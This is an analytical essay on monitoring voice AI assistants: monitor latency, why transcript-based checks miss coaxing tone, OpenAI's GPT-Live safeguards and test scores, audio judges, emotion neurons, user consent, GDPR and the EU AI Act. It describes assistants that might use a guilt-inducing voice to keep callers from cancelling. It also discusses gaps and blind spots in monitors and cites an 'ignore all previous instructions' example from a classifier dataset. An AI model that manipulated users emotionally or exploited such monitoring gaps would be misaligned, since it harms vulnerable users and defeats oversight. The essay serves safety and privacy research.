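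Shorter segments reduce the wait but give the monitor less context. "You could double the dose" is alarming by itself but harmless if the next words are "but that would be dangerous". A monitor could instead check the latest two seconds of speech every half second. It would then have a result at most 1.3 seconds after any word, but it would run four times as many checks and have more chances to raise a false alarm.

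Even so, without a delay a monitor can only stop what comes after the phrase that triggers it. How much this matters depends on the harm. Instructions for making a weapon take hundreds of words, so cutting them off after seven words prevents nearly all the damage. But an insult, someone's password or "please don't leave me" fits within seven words. The assistant can apologise or correct itself, but it can't take back a spoken sentence the way a chat window can remove a written one.

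Monitoring can keep up more easily with turn-based models, because they can generate speech faster than it plays. If a model generates at four times playback speed, the first two-second segment is ready after half a second and its check finishes at 1.3 seconds, when the user has heard about three words. The second segment passes its check at 1.8 seconds, just before it starts to play, so the user can hear unchecked speech only from the first segment. A full-duplex model can't generate as far ahead and still react to what the user is doing at that moment.

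Checks on the user's speech face the same delay. If a caller says something alarming, and the assistant starts to answer after 0.32 seconds but the check takes 0.8 seconds, the assistant will have been talking for about half a second when the check finishes.

### Two readings with one transcript

A faster check would still miss some harm if it worked only from text. Suppose a caller asks to cancel a subscription and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to leave?" In a brisk voice, this is a routine confirmation, but if the assistant says it slowly, with a catch in its voice, a lonely caller may feel guilty and stay.

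Let $x_1$ be the neutral recording, $x_2$ the coaxing one, $T$ the transcription software and $m$ the monitor. Then

$$T(x_1) = T(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; m(T(x_1)) = m(T(x_2))$$

The monitor must flag both recordings or neither. If it flags both, it will interrupt every assistant that confirms a cancellation. A better language model wouldn't help, because the difference between the recordings is lost before anything reaches the monitor.

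Transcripts can still reveal manipulation in the wording, such as a companion chatbot telling a user it will be heartbroken if they go. They don't reveal cases where the words are acceptable but the delivery pressures the user, or where the assistant answers a miserable "I'm fine" as though the user had said it cheerfully.

A company could add labels such as "[softly]" to the transcript, but the monitor would then depend on what the labelling software can distinguish. Labelling the assistant's voice should be easier than labelling the user's, since the company has a clean recording of it and may have chosen its style. Simple measurements of pace, pitch and loudness might be enough to show whether the assistant speaks more slowly whenever someone tries to cancel.

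### GPT-Live's safeguards

OpenAI says that GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT's voice feature, has a streaming monitor that checks both the user's input and the model's output as the conversation unfolds. If the monitor detects potentially unsafe content, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. OpenAI designed these protections to match those for its text models, with some additions for voice.

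Having several responses helps with the timing problem, because a mild one can come earlier. Let $p$ be the monitor's estimate that something harmful is happening, $H$ the cost of letting it continue and $C$ the cost of intervening by mistake. Intervening is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If needlessly steering a reply is a twentieth as bad as missing the harm, the monitor should steer once $p$ exceeds about 5%. If wrongly ending a call is half as bad as missing the harm, the monitor should end the call only once $p$ exceeds 33%. It can therefore steer a reply on weak evidence and collect a few more seconds of speech before doing anything drastic. Ending a call is also risky when someone is in distress, because it leaves them alone, and they can't read a list of helplines if they're driving.

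OpenAI gives no figures for how long its checks take, how many words get through or how often the monitor interrupts by mistake. It also doesn't say whether the monitor checks the sound or only a transcript. The red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave before its release, tested it with the system-level protections switched off. Their categories included emotional reliance, "scams and manipulation" and voices that sound like a child's. OpenAI concludes from the later rounds of testing that its fixes are robust, but those rounds tested the model's training, not the monitor.

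### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI publishes scores for the model's replies in two sets of difficult tests, one using production prompts and the other synthetic prompts. The production prompts come from real recordings by users who had agreed to share them. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI generated text from its safety policies, focusing on difficult cases, and converted it to speech. Each cell below gives the score for Advanced Voice Mode, then the score for its GPT-Live successor. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

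| Category | Production, full model | Production, mini | Synthetic, full model | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
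| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

Most scores rose, some by a lot. In emotional reliance, the category closest to concerns about expressive voices, the full model's failures fell from 28% to 9% on synthetic prompts but rose from 12% to 18% on real ones.

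OpenAI notes that the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, but this is limited reassurance because the test was probably small. If the two scores came from independent samples, a drop of that size would be significant with more than about 270 prompts each. With 200 prompts each, for example, the data would be compatible with anything from a drop of 13 points to a gain of one. The new model could therefore be considerably worse, although the test can't establish that it is worse at all.

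GPT-Live-1's lower score is harder to dismiss because the choice of prompts should have favored it. OpenAI built each production category around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal replies. A new model should look better on a test made from its predecessor's mistakes, even if the two are equally good overall.

OpenAI says the two sets differ because synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are longer and more ambiguous and include persistent attempts to steer the model. It adds that failures on real prompts can be subtler and less severe. This seems right. Emotional reliance tends to develop through long, ambiguous conversations, so the production result deserves more weight for that risk.

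Neither set of scores shows how GPT-Live sounds. For the production prompts, OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response for safety, but it doesn't make clear whether the model receives the recording or only the transcript. If the model receives only the transcript, the test leaves out the user's tone. OpenAI also doesn't mention grading the tone of the replies in either set. In its tests of text models, it uses language models as graders, and a grader that only reads "I'll miss you" can't tell whether the words were spoken lightly or in a hurt voice.

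These figures are for the models OpenAI launched in July 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1.

### Classifying the sound directly

One remedy is to skip the transcript. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe a monitor that classifies the sound of a user's speech as safe or malicious. It comes from the company Emvo and uses the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. The monitor averages the vectors that the encoder produces:

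$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector for moment $t$, $T$ is the number of moments and $h$ is the average. A small network turns $h$ into a probability that the speech is malicious. Because the classifier doesn't need a transcript, it takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that transcribing the speech and then checking the text would take 250 to 320 milliseconds.

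On 947 test clips, the monitor missed 7 of the 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones. The 90 milliseconds is only the check time, $c$ in the earlier formula. The monitor classifies each clip as a whole, and the clips averaged eight seconds, so most of the wait comes from $L$, the clip's length. Cutting the speech into shorter clips might reduce accuracy, since two of the seven missed clips were under two seconds long.

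False alarms also add up over a call, even at a low rate. If a user speaks for five minutes, the monitor classifies about 38 eight-second clips. In the test, it wrongly flagged one of 647 safe clips. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 6% of such calls, assuming errors are independent. But an estimate based on a single error is unreliable. The test result is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.9%, at which the monitor would wrongly flag more than a quarter of calls. The one safe clip it flagged had overlapping speakers and a non-native accent, which suggests that some people could get far more false alarms than others.

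VoiceSHIELD-Small is also far from being a monitor for emotional manipulation, because it screens what users say to an assistant, not how the assistant sounds. Many of its malicious clips contain telltale words, such as a request to ignore all previous instructions, so its high score doesn't show that it uses tone. Averaging across a clip is a poor way to catch a brief change of voice, because one second of pleading contributes at most an eighth of the average for an eight-second clip. Ranjan and colleagues recorded actors speaking English in studios and warn that telephone lines, background noise and other accents may reduce accuracy. They recommend using the model as one layer of protection among several.

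The approach could still work for the assistant's own voice. Developers would need recordings of the same sentences in neutral and coaxing voices, so that a classifier couldn't rely on the words. Someone would also have to decide which of those recordings are manipulative, which is harder than recognising an attempt to steal a password.

### Audio models as judges

A large audio model used as a judge could process the context as well as the sound, but Miller and colleagues found that such judges may ignore the speaker's tone. They tested this with what they call a counterfactual audit. They took 189 neutrally worded sentences, produced each in two emotional voices, such as angry and sad, and wrote a suitable reply to each version. The judge receives one recording and both replies, and has to choose the reply that fits. A judge that relies only on the words will score 50%, because the words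 are the same in both versions.

In an easier version, the judge receives both recordings and both replies and has to match them. A harder version uses conversations of about ten turns, in which a user becomes frustrated when the assistant fails at one of two tasks. The transcript is the same whichever failure upset the user, so the judge can tell which reply is right only from when the voice changes. The table gives results for four of the eleven models. "Hint" means that the judge was told to attend to emotion and tone or, in long conversations, to follow where the emotion changed.

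| Judge | One recording, no hint | One recording, hint | Both recordings, hint | Long conversation, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 65% | 91% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 60% | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 54% | 56% | 49% |
| Voxtral Small | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Median human listener | not tested | 63% | not tested | 90% |

On a single recording, even the best model was only about as accurate as a typical person. In long conversations, people were right about nine times in ten, while every model scored close to chance. The result for long conversations is more worrying because monitoring a real call often requires working out when a user became upset and why.

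Miller and colleagues also asked each judge to identify the user's emotion from the recording and, separately, to choose a reply when the emotion was given in writing. Even in cases where Gemini 3 Pro did both correctly, it chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. A company that tests only whether its monitor can recognise emotion could therefore overestimate how well the monitor judges replies.

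The models' success with two recordings suggests a way to improve them. An auditor could synthesise a neutral reading of the assistant's words and have the judge compare it with what the assistant said. This would take extra time, so it would suit reviews after a call better than live monitoring. The method is also untested for this purpose. In the audit, models judged which reply suited the *user's* tone, and a model that can do that may still miss coaxing in an assistant's voice.

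Most of the recordings were synthetic, but the models showed a similar pattern of successes and failures on real human speech. Newer models may do better, and anyone who wants to use one as a monitor can run the same audit on it first.

### Reading emotion inside the model

Monitors that examine only the output can't tell whether an assistant softened its voice because the user sounded sad. The model's internal activity might show this. To find emotion neurons in audio models, Zhao and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active during speech with each emotion. They then scored the neuron by its margin:

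$$s = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)}$$

Here $P^{(1)}$ is the neuron's activity rate for the emotion it responds to most, and $P^{(2)}$ is its rate for the emotion with the next-highest rate. A neuron that is active 40% of the time for sad speech and 15% for the next-highest emotion scores 0.25. The researchers kept the top 0.5% of neurons. Beyond about 50 clips, more recordings in the same language didn't help them find neurons that also worked in other languages.

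The researchers then found that switching off the neurons for an emotion made the model worse at recognising that emotion, and amplifying them made it better. These neurons therefore contribute to the model's answers and aren't just active at the same time. The effects were strongest for anger, happiness and sadness, and weaker for fear and neutral speech.

During a call, a company could record when the "sad" neurons become active and whether the assistant changes its offer soon afterwards. Recording would add little delay, because the model already computes this activity. After the call, the company could run the conversation again with those neurons switched off. If the assistant no longer uses a soft voice, the user's apparent sadness was probably part of the reason it used one.

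Zhao and colleagues tested emotion recognition, not monitoring, so this is not yet a proven safeguard. They also selected neurons using only clips that the model had classified correctly, so the neurons may be less informative when it misreads someone. The selected neurons differ so much between languages that a monitor built on English calls could fail on calls in other languages. Outside auditors would need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial products. Even with access, auditors could use a neuron that responds to sadness to see what influenced the reply, but they could not tell from it whether the influence was kind or exploitative.

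### A written record alongside the speech

Moshi, a full-duplex model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, generates the text of its words slightly before the matching audio. Kyutai did this mainly to improve what the model says, but the text could also feed a monitor. Ranjan and colleagues put transcription at 180 to 220 milliseconds and checking the text at 50 to 100, so a ready-made text stream would remove most of the delay.

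For a monitor to stop a phrase before the user hears any of it, the text would have to run well ahead of the sound. A two-second lead would give the monitor five words in advance. But the model would then have to choose those words two seconds early, so it would react more slowly when the user sighs or interrupts.

Moshi's text stream, like any other transcript, doesn't record how the words sound. A developer could add a written plan for the voice to it. The research system EmoOmni already produces such speaking instructions. A monitor could flag an instruction such as "sound hurt so that the user stays" before the speech begins. The plan is useful only if the voice follows it, so someone would still need to compare a sample of plans with the recordings.

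OpenAI lets developers write instructions for GPT-Live-1's voice, and these are easier to inspect than live speech. A reviewer could read them before the first call and find any that tell the assistant to sound disappointed when a customer wants to cancel. This would catch manipulation that a company asks for in its instructions, but not manipulation that the model learned in training.

### Patterns that appear only across many calls

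Checking conversations one at a time would miss some manipulation. The problem may be visible only across many conversations, such as when an assistant uses a warm voice only with callers who hesitate.

Suppose a voice assistant uses a warm voice in 60% of calls where the customer pauses and 40% of other calls. An auditor would need about 95 calls of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A busy call centre handles that many in a morning. A customer who calls once a week would take more than three and a half years to make 190 calls, so an auditor could not realistically establish the pattern from that customer's calls alone.

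Pooling calls works when the assistant treats all hesitant customers alike, but it can fail if the assistant adapts to individuals. Suppose the assistant has learned to sound warm with half of the hesitant customers and urgent with the other half. Its average tone with hesitant customers could then match its average tone with everyone else. An auditor would have to look for unusual variation between customers as well as differences in the average.

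Dependence also develops over time. After launching GPT-5.1, a text model, OpenAI described live measurements of emotional reliance, mental health problems and self-harm. Such measurements can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing, while tests before launch focus on cases closer to the worst. Live measurements could do the same for voice, but a company that only counted bad replies would miss a user whose calls grow from ten minutes a day to two hours even though no reply breaks a rule. To notice that, the company has to link one person's sessions.

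A monitor can sometimes link sessions without recordings. The dates and lengths of calls show whether someone is using an assistant more and more. With a transcript, a monitor can also measure how long calls continue after the user first says goodbye. Neither measure shows why the user stayed, so a company might use them to choose which cases to review more closely.

Human reviewers can check only a small share of live speech. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Audio would take longer to review because people can't skim it as they can text. If a million people each talked for ten minutes a day, they would produce about 167,000 hours of audio daily. Reviewing all of it would take nearly 28,000 people listening for six hours a day. Reviewing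 a random 0.1% would take 28 people, which is enough to find a common problem but would miss most of the calls where someone is in danger.

### The privacy cost of keeping audio

To compare an assistant's tone across months, a company has to keep either recordings or measurements taken from them. Ten minutes of continuous speech, recorded at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, takes up about 19 megabytes, while its transcript takes about nine kilobytes. Most of the extra data is of little interest, but some of it can be used to identify the speaker, gives clues to their age and health, or contains the voices of other people in the room. Someone who steals the recordings could use them to clone a voice, and future software may extract information from them that nobody can obtain today.

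The former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's account felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Someone reviewing recordings would also hear people crying. Personal details are also harder to remove from recordings than from text. OpenAI took steps to de-identify the user recordings behind its production prompts, but friends would still recognise a speaker's voice after the name was deleted.

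Companies can reduce this privacy risk by keeping the assistant's audio and deleting the user's. The assistant's voice is synthetic, so recordings of it expose much less about the user, although its words may still repeat what the user said. Before deleting the user's audio, the company could save a few measurements from it, such as the length of each pause. An auditor could then check, without listening to any customer, whether the assistant softens its voice after long pauses.

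These measurements carry their own risk, because a company could use a year-long record of a caller's every hesitation to time its offers. Reading emotion neurons carries a similar risk, since it would turn implicit sensing into an explicit record of how sad each caller seemed, which the assistant never needed to produce. If a company collects such data for safety, it should keep the data from its sales team and delete it on a fixed schedule.

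Auditors can avoid using customers' data by making test calls in which only the caller's tone varies. This works well for testing how an assistant treats new callers. To detect a tactic that develops over months, auditors would have to maintain test accounts with believable histories and moods, and a company that recognised those accounts could make its assistant behave well with them.

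## Whether users and bystanders can consent

Some people object to a machine estimating their feelings without permission, even if the estimate is right and nobody is worse off. A monitor that caught every manipulative reply would not resolve this objection. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether people who talk to a voice assistant, or near one, can give that permission.

### The mental privacy argument

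On the mental privacy view, a company wrongs a caller if its assistant correctly infers from the caller's voice that they are grieving, even if the assistant deletes the inference without using it. Someone who secretly reads a diary and puts it back wrongs its owner in much the same way.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now holds a version of this view. He told the business technology site Verdict that some uses of AI violate human rights so deeply that no gain in accuracy or legal safeguard could make them acceptable. He argued that freedom, unlike privacy, is an absolute right. The article links this to freedom of expression, but human rights law allows states to restrict that freedom. The law treats inner freedom of thought as absolute, so the argument works only if estimating a mood interferes with thought. That is hard to believe of a program that registers one sigh,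 but more plausible if people who live with such a device start to guard how they sound at home.

The usual reply to the argument that assistants need permission to infer emotion from a voice is that people do this to each other all the time. Nobody asks permission before noticing that a friend sounds upset, and a voice isn't closed to others the way a diary is. This seems to me a good answer to the broadest version of the argument, which would also condemn an assistant for noticing that a caller is gasping. But a friend doesn't usually store what they hear, sell it or work for a company with something to sell. Permission therefore matters more for keeping an estimate of someone's emotion, or using it for the company's purposes, than for answering gently in the moment.

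The argument is also in tension with the claim that emotion recognition doesn't work, although campaigners often make both. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who say "I'm fine", a flat voice raised the probability of sadness only from 20% to 33%, which reveals little about anyone's mind. The two objections fit together best if the wrong lies in treating people according to a guess about their feelings, whether or not the guess is right.

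### Why it is hard to agree or refuse

A customer can't speak to a voice assistant without revealing some pitch, loudness and pace, though they can decline to give information such as an address. Typing is the only way to withhold tone completely, and it isn't an option for someone who is driving or can't use a keyboard.

Users also can't see what a company infers. A request to "process your audio" could cover transcription, a mood score or a year of mood scores. With implicit sensing, even the company may not know what the model infers. An honest notice might read, "Your voice goes straight to the model, and how you sound may change how it answers." That is clear, but it doesn't tell users whether sounding sad gets them a softer voice or a worse offer. The company could test this and include the result.

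Spotify obtained a patent on analysing users' voices and background noise to infer their emotional state, gender, age and accent, and combining this with their listening history to recommend music. Someone who asks Spotify to play jazz has not thereby agreed to let it infer their mood from the recording. In April 2021, Spotify told Access Now that it had never put the invention into a product and had no plans to. Verdict reported that Access Now, Fight for the Future and a coalition of more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations asked Spotify in May to promise never to use, license or sell the technology. Spotify did not make that promise by their deadline of 18 May. A patent is weak evidence of what a company does, but Spotify's statement that it had no plans did not rule out using the technology later.

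Amazon's Halo wristband, launched in 2020 and shut down in 2023, had a feature called Tone that scored the wearer's voice for energy and positivity. Wearers had to turn Tone on, and they could see the scores. Amazon said that the wearer's phone analyzed the speech samples and then deleted them. It presented Tone as a guide to how wearers sounded to other people, which is a more defensible claim than knowing how they felt. For the wearer, this was close to a model of informed consent.

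### Other people in the room

Wearers first recorded a voice profile so that Tone could distinguish their voices from other people's. This protects bystanders from being scored, but the microphone still picks them up, and it requires a voiceprint of the user, which is more sensitive than an ordinary recording. To get separate consent from each member of a household, an assistant would have to recognise all of them.

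Asking everyone would often fail anyway. If 80% of people would agree to emotion sensing, and they decide independently, the chance that four people at a dinner table all agree is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

Guests may not know that there is an assistant to object to, and a visiting child can't give meaningful consent. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, warns that ChatGPT's Live mode "may respond when people are speaking to one another". If users choose to share their audio clips for training, OpenAI's staff may review them. Only the account holder controls that setting, even when a clip includes a guest's voice. Companies also can't count on models to give discreet replies, since some models in *VoxSafeBench* rarely adjusted theirs when other people were within earshot.

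### ChatGPT's last transcript-based voice

Until 11 December 2026, ChatGPT users can choose Standard, the cascaded voice option, in which the model that writes the reply receives only their words. OpenAI says it will retire Standard and Advanced on that date and automatically switch users who selected either one to Live, which runs on GPT-Live.

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it listed lost information among the drawbacks of the cascade, but that loss benefited people who didn't want to share their mood.

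After the change, ChatGPT Voice will have no general option that works from a transcript alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that Advanced will keep handling live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can. Advanced also processes sound, so it is not a transcript-only option. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) reports that some corporate customers, including those under the US government's FedRAMP security standard, will switch later.

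The closest substitute is Dictation, which turns a recording into text that the user can edit before sending. Dictation isn't a spoken conversation, and OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*, as of June 2026, describes a longer retention period than Live's.

| Option | What the replying model receives | How long OpenAI keeps the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, until 11 December | Transcript | Deletes it after transcription |
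| Live | Sound | 30 days |
| Dictation | Text the user can edit | As long as the chat stays in the history |

OpenAI may keep audio longer than these normal periods for security or legal reasons, or if the user has shared it for training. Standard was the only option that both withheld tone of voice from the model that replied and deleted the recording promptly. Doing both is still feasible, at least for dictation, since Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* describes converting speech to text for its assistant Claude and then deleting the recording.

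Few people may miss Standard for its use of transcripts. OpenAI says nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT already uses Live. It planned to retire Standard in September 2025 but backed down after complaints. The complaints quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* are about the quality of the answers and the voice, which one user valued for being "calm, neutral, consistent". OpenAI also doesn't claim that Live infers emotion. Still, people who chose a transcript-based mode didn't, by doing so, agree to use a model that processes the sound of their voice.

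### When a voice is sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and the UK has kept a very similar version. Under it, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs one of six legal bases to process it. Consent is one, but others include performing a contract and the company's legitimate interests, so a company doesn't always need consent.

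Companies may process special categories of data only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. Health data is one of these categories. Biometric data counts only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and emotion is not listed. The classification of a recording therefore depends on what the company does with it, as these likely outcomes for someone who says "I'm fine" show.

| What the company does | Special-category data? |
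|---|---|
| Transcribes the words | No, unless the words reveal something sensitive |
| Makes a voiceprint to recognise the speaker | Yes, biometric |
| Labels the voice "sad, 0.6" to choose a gentler reply | Usually not |
| Lets a speech model respond to tone without a label | Usually not |
| Flags possible depression | Yes, health |

An assistant's records of a user's sadness may eventually count as data about depression. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can fall into a special category if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A single "sad" label probably doesn't reveal an illness, but six months of such labels might.

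Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. Explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as a signed form or a recorded "yes" to a clear question. Continuing to talk after a notice wouldn't be enough. A caller who has to accept mood analysis to cancel a subscription isn't choosing freely, so the company would need to offer another way to cancel. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its guidelines on voice assistants that EU privacy rules for devices require consent to access data for purposes other than carrying out the user's request. Illinois has its own consent rules for voiceprints, and the EU's AI Act requires informing people about some emotion recognition.

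The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a host who leaves an assistant on at dinner probably breaks no rule. That exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the assistant, which still needs a legal basis for processing the guests' voices.

Regulators have been sceptical. In 2021 the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor called for a ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for certain health and research uses. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned in October 2022 that it had not yet seen emotion analysis technology that met data protection requirements, and that such systems might never work. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition dubious and risky after examining its use in customer service, wearable devices and chatbots. It found that people don't always know that a system is analysing their emotions. It treated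 the question of whether society wants this at all as a separate, ethical one.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, a little under €700,000, for using software that estimated customers' emotions from recorded calls and helped decide whom to call back. The bank had relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and had not properly informed its customers. The GDPR can therefore apply to emotion analysis even when it isn't classed as biometric. It is harder to enforce against implicit sensing, which produces no list of emotion scores for an inspector to find.

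### GPT-4o's rule about speakers

Companies can also restrict what a model infers. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it defined two kinds of inference from audio. Ungrounded inferences concern traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or sexual preference. Sensitive trait attribution covers traits that someone plausibly could determine from audio, such as an accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge when attributing sensitive traits, as in "they sound like they have a British accent". The model handled 84% of such requests correctly at release, up from 60% in an early version.

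Emotion appears in neither list of examples, although testers did examine "emotional perception". Where it belongs depends on whether anyone can read emotion from a voice, which is disputed. Someone who thinks tone reveals almost nothing would class "is this person sad?" as ungrounded, while someone who thinks it reveals a little would want the hedged answer. The hedged answer fits the evidence better and leaves room for the speaker to disagree.

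However, the rule governs how the model answers questions about a speaker, so it offers little protection against silent adaptation. A model could decline to discuss someone's mood and still adapt its next reply to it. OpenAI lists speaker identification and sensitive traits among the subjects of its adversarial testing of GPT-Live but publishes no figures for them.

### Masking emotion with noise

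People who don't trust a company's rules can try to disguise their voices. Testa, Xiao and colleagues built a device called DARE-GP that plays a quiet sound while someone talks to a smart speaker (*Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion*, 2023). The sound is meant to confuse an emotion recogniser without spoiling the transcript.

It consists of three tones, each with its own pitch, loudness, start time and length. The software finds them by a process modelled on evolution. It generates many random sets of tones, mixes each with labelled recordings, keeps the best sets, combines and alters them, and repeats. It scores each set by

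$$\text{fitness} = D \times T$$

$D$ measures deception by how far the tones lower a stand-in recogniser's score for the correct emotion, with a bonus for every recording the recogniser gets wrong. $T$ measures whether the speech can still be transcribed, and falls to zero if the tones change any transcript or push the transcriber's confidence below a threshold. Loud noise would fool any recogniser, but its fitness would be zero because it would also drown out the words.

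Testa and colleagues then tried the finished sound on seven recognisers that DARE-GP had not trained against. They counted an attempt as a success if the recogniser got the emotion wrong and the transcript was right. DARE-GP succeeded 67% to 85% of the time against six of them but only 30% against the seventh, which used wav2vec, a network that learns its own features from audio. The best rival method succeeded 19% to 46% of the time.

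The device also worked on real Amazon Echo speakers. Its small loudspeaker touches the Echo, so vibrations pass through the casing and the Echo's directional microphones can't easily filter them out. It succeeded about 81% of the time when recorded speech played a foot away, and 71% at nine feet. Alexa got only 1% to 2% of words wrong. An automatic version, which started the sound 0.15 seconds after the wake word, succeeded 74% of the time. That is useful but unreliable, because if failures are independent, it would succeed only about 5% of the time on all of ten commands whose emotion the recogniser would otherwise have identified.

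All the speech came from actors, and the final tests used only two actresses. Testa and colleagues also had to tune the sound with labelled recordings of the people it protects. A version tuned on other speakers failed, so guests get no reliable protection. The team assumed that the company has no clean recordings of the user, which is doubtful if the user owned the speaker before buying the device.

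DARE-GP also produces a wrong emotion label rather than no label. One recogniser labelled more than 80% of the masked recordings sad or angry, so a contented user might get a response meant for a miserable one. The tones don't hide pauses either, so the cancellation line that softened its offer whenever a caller hesitated could still do so.

The method suits a cascaded assistant because the assistant uses only the words, which the tones preserve. A speech model uses the sound itself, so the tones could disturb its turn-taking as well as any reading of emotion. The tones last up to four seconds after a wake word, but a conversation with GPT-Live can go on for many minutes without one. If the model senses emotion implicitly, it also produces no label to check, so a user couldn't tell whether the tones had hidden their emotion. The method did poorly against wav2vec, and it may do poorly against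 speech models too, since they also learn their own features.

Changing the voice before it leaves the user's device would fit speech models better. Testa and colleagues describe an earlier system, EDGY, that separates the words from the rest of the voice and resynthesises the speech. It made emotion, age, accent and gender harder to classify, but reduced word accuracy somewhat. It could also protect guests if the device processed everything its microphone picked up.

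*Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (Soumik, Mithsara and Shahid, 2025) reports that changing pitch and tempo obscures emotion from neural networks and large language models on three datasets. This would work for a voice message, but a live call limits changes in tempo. Slowing speech by 10% would put the user six seconds behind after a minute of talking, and no device can play words before the user says them. Tools that anonymise a voice may not hide emotion either. The systems compared in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) aim to conceal who is speaking while preserving emotion.

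### What a user should be able to switch off

A switch labelled "emotion detection" would do little if it only deleted labels, because the model could still respond to tone. A meaningful control would limit what reaches the part of the system that chooses the reply. With $w$, $v$ and $y$ again standing for the words, the rest of the recording and the reply, switching tone off should mean

$$p(y \mid w, v) = p(y \mid w)$$

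A cascade achieves this if its transcript leaves out sighs and the length of pauses, and if the transcriber's errors don't depend on the speaker's tone. But this makes the assistant slower and clumsier at taking turns, and unable to detect a caller gasping for breath.

A middle setting could avoid some of that. GPT-Live already passes harder questions to a text model. A company could let the voice model use pauses and pitch only to decide when to speak, have the text model write every reply from a transcript, and read the replies out in a steady voice. Users who want an assistant to notice distress could leave tone analysis on for that purpose and forbid its use in sales, although outsiders would find it harder to check that the company complied.

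Storage needs a separate switch because a company can withhold tone from the model and still store the recording, as Dictation shows. To protect bystanders, the assistant could switch to transcript-only mode when it detects a second voice, without trying to identify the speaker. Users should be able to change these settings by voice or on a screen, and companies shouldn't charge people more or deny them service for turning tone off.

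Anyone could test the main switch by playing the assistant recordings of the same sentence in a cheerful voice and a miserable one, many times each. If the switch works, the replies to the two recordings should differ no more than the replies to a single recording differ from each other.

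## What the EU AI Act prohibits, permits and requires

The EU's AI Act has rules specifically for emotion recognition, but it gives users no right to switch tone analysis off. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, and in some cases only requires companies to tell people what they are doing. Its duties fall mainly on providers, which develop a system or place it on the market, and deployers, which use it under their own authority. A company outside the EU may also have to comply if people in the EU use its system's output.

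The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in guidelines how it interprets the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Noticing a raised voice and inferring anger

Under Article 3(39), an emotion recognition system is an AI system "for the purpose of" working out people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data derived by technical processing from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, the Act's does not require that the data allow someone to identify the person. Measurements of a caller's pitch can therefore count as biometric data even if nobody could recognise the caller from them.

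The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that Recital 14, one of the opening paragraphs that explain the Act's aims, calls for interpreting "biometric data" in light of the GDPR. If a court gave that recital priority, many voice systems would fall outside the definition.

Written words are not biometric data, so a cascaded assistant that infers from a transcript that a caller is sad is probably not an emotion recognition system under the Act, however accurate it is.

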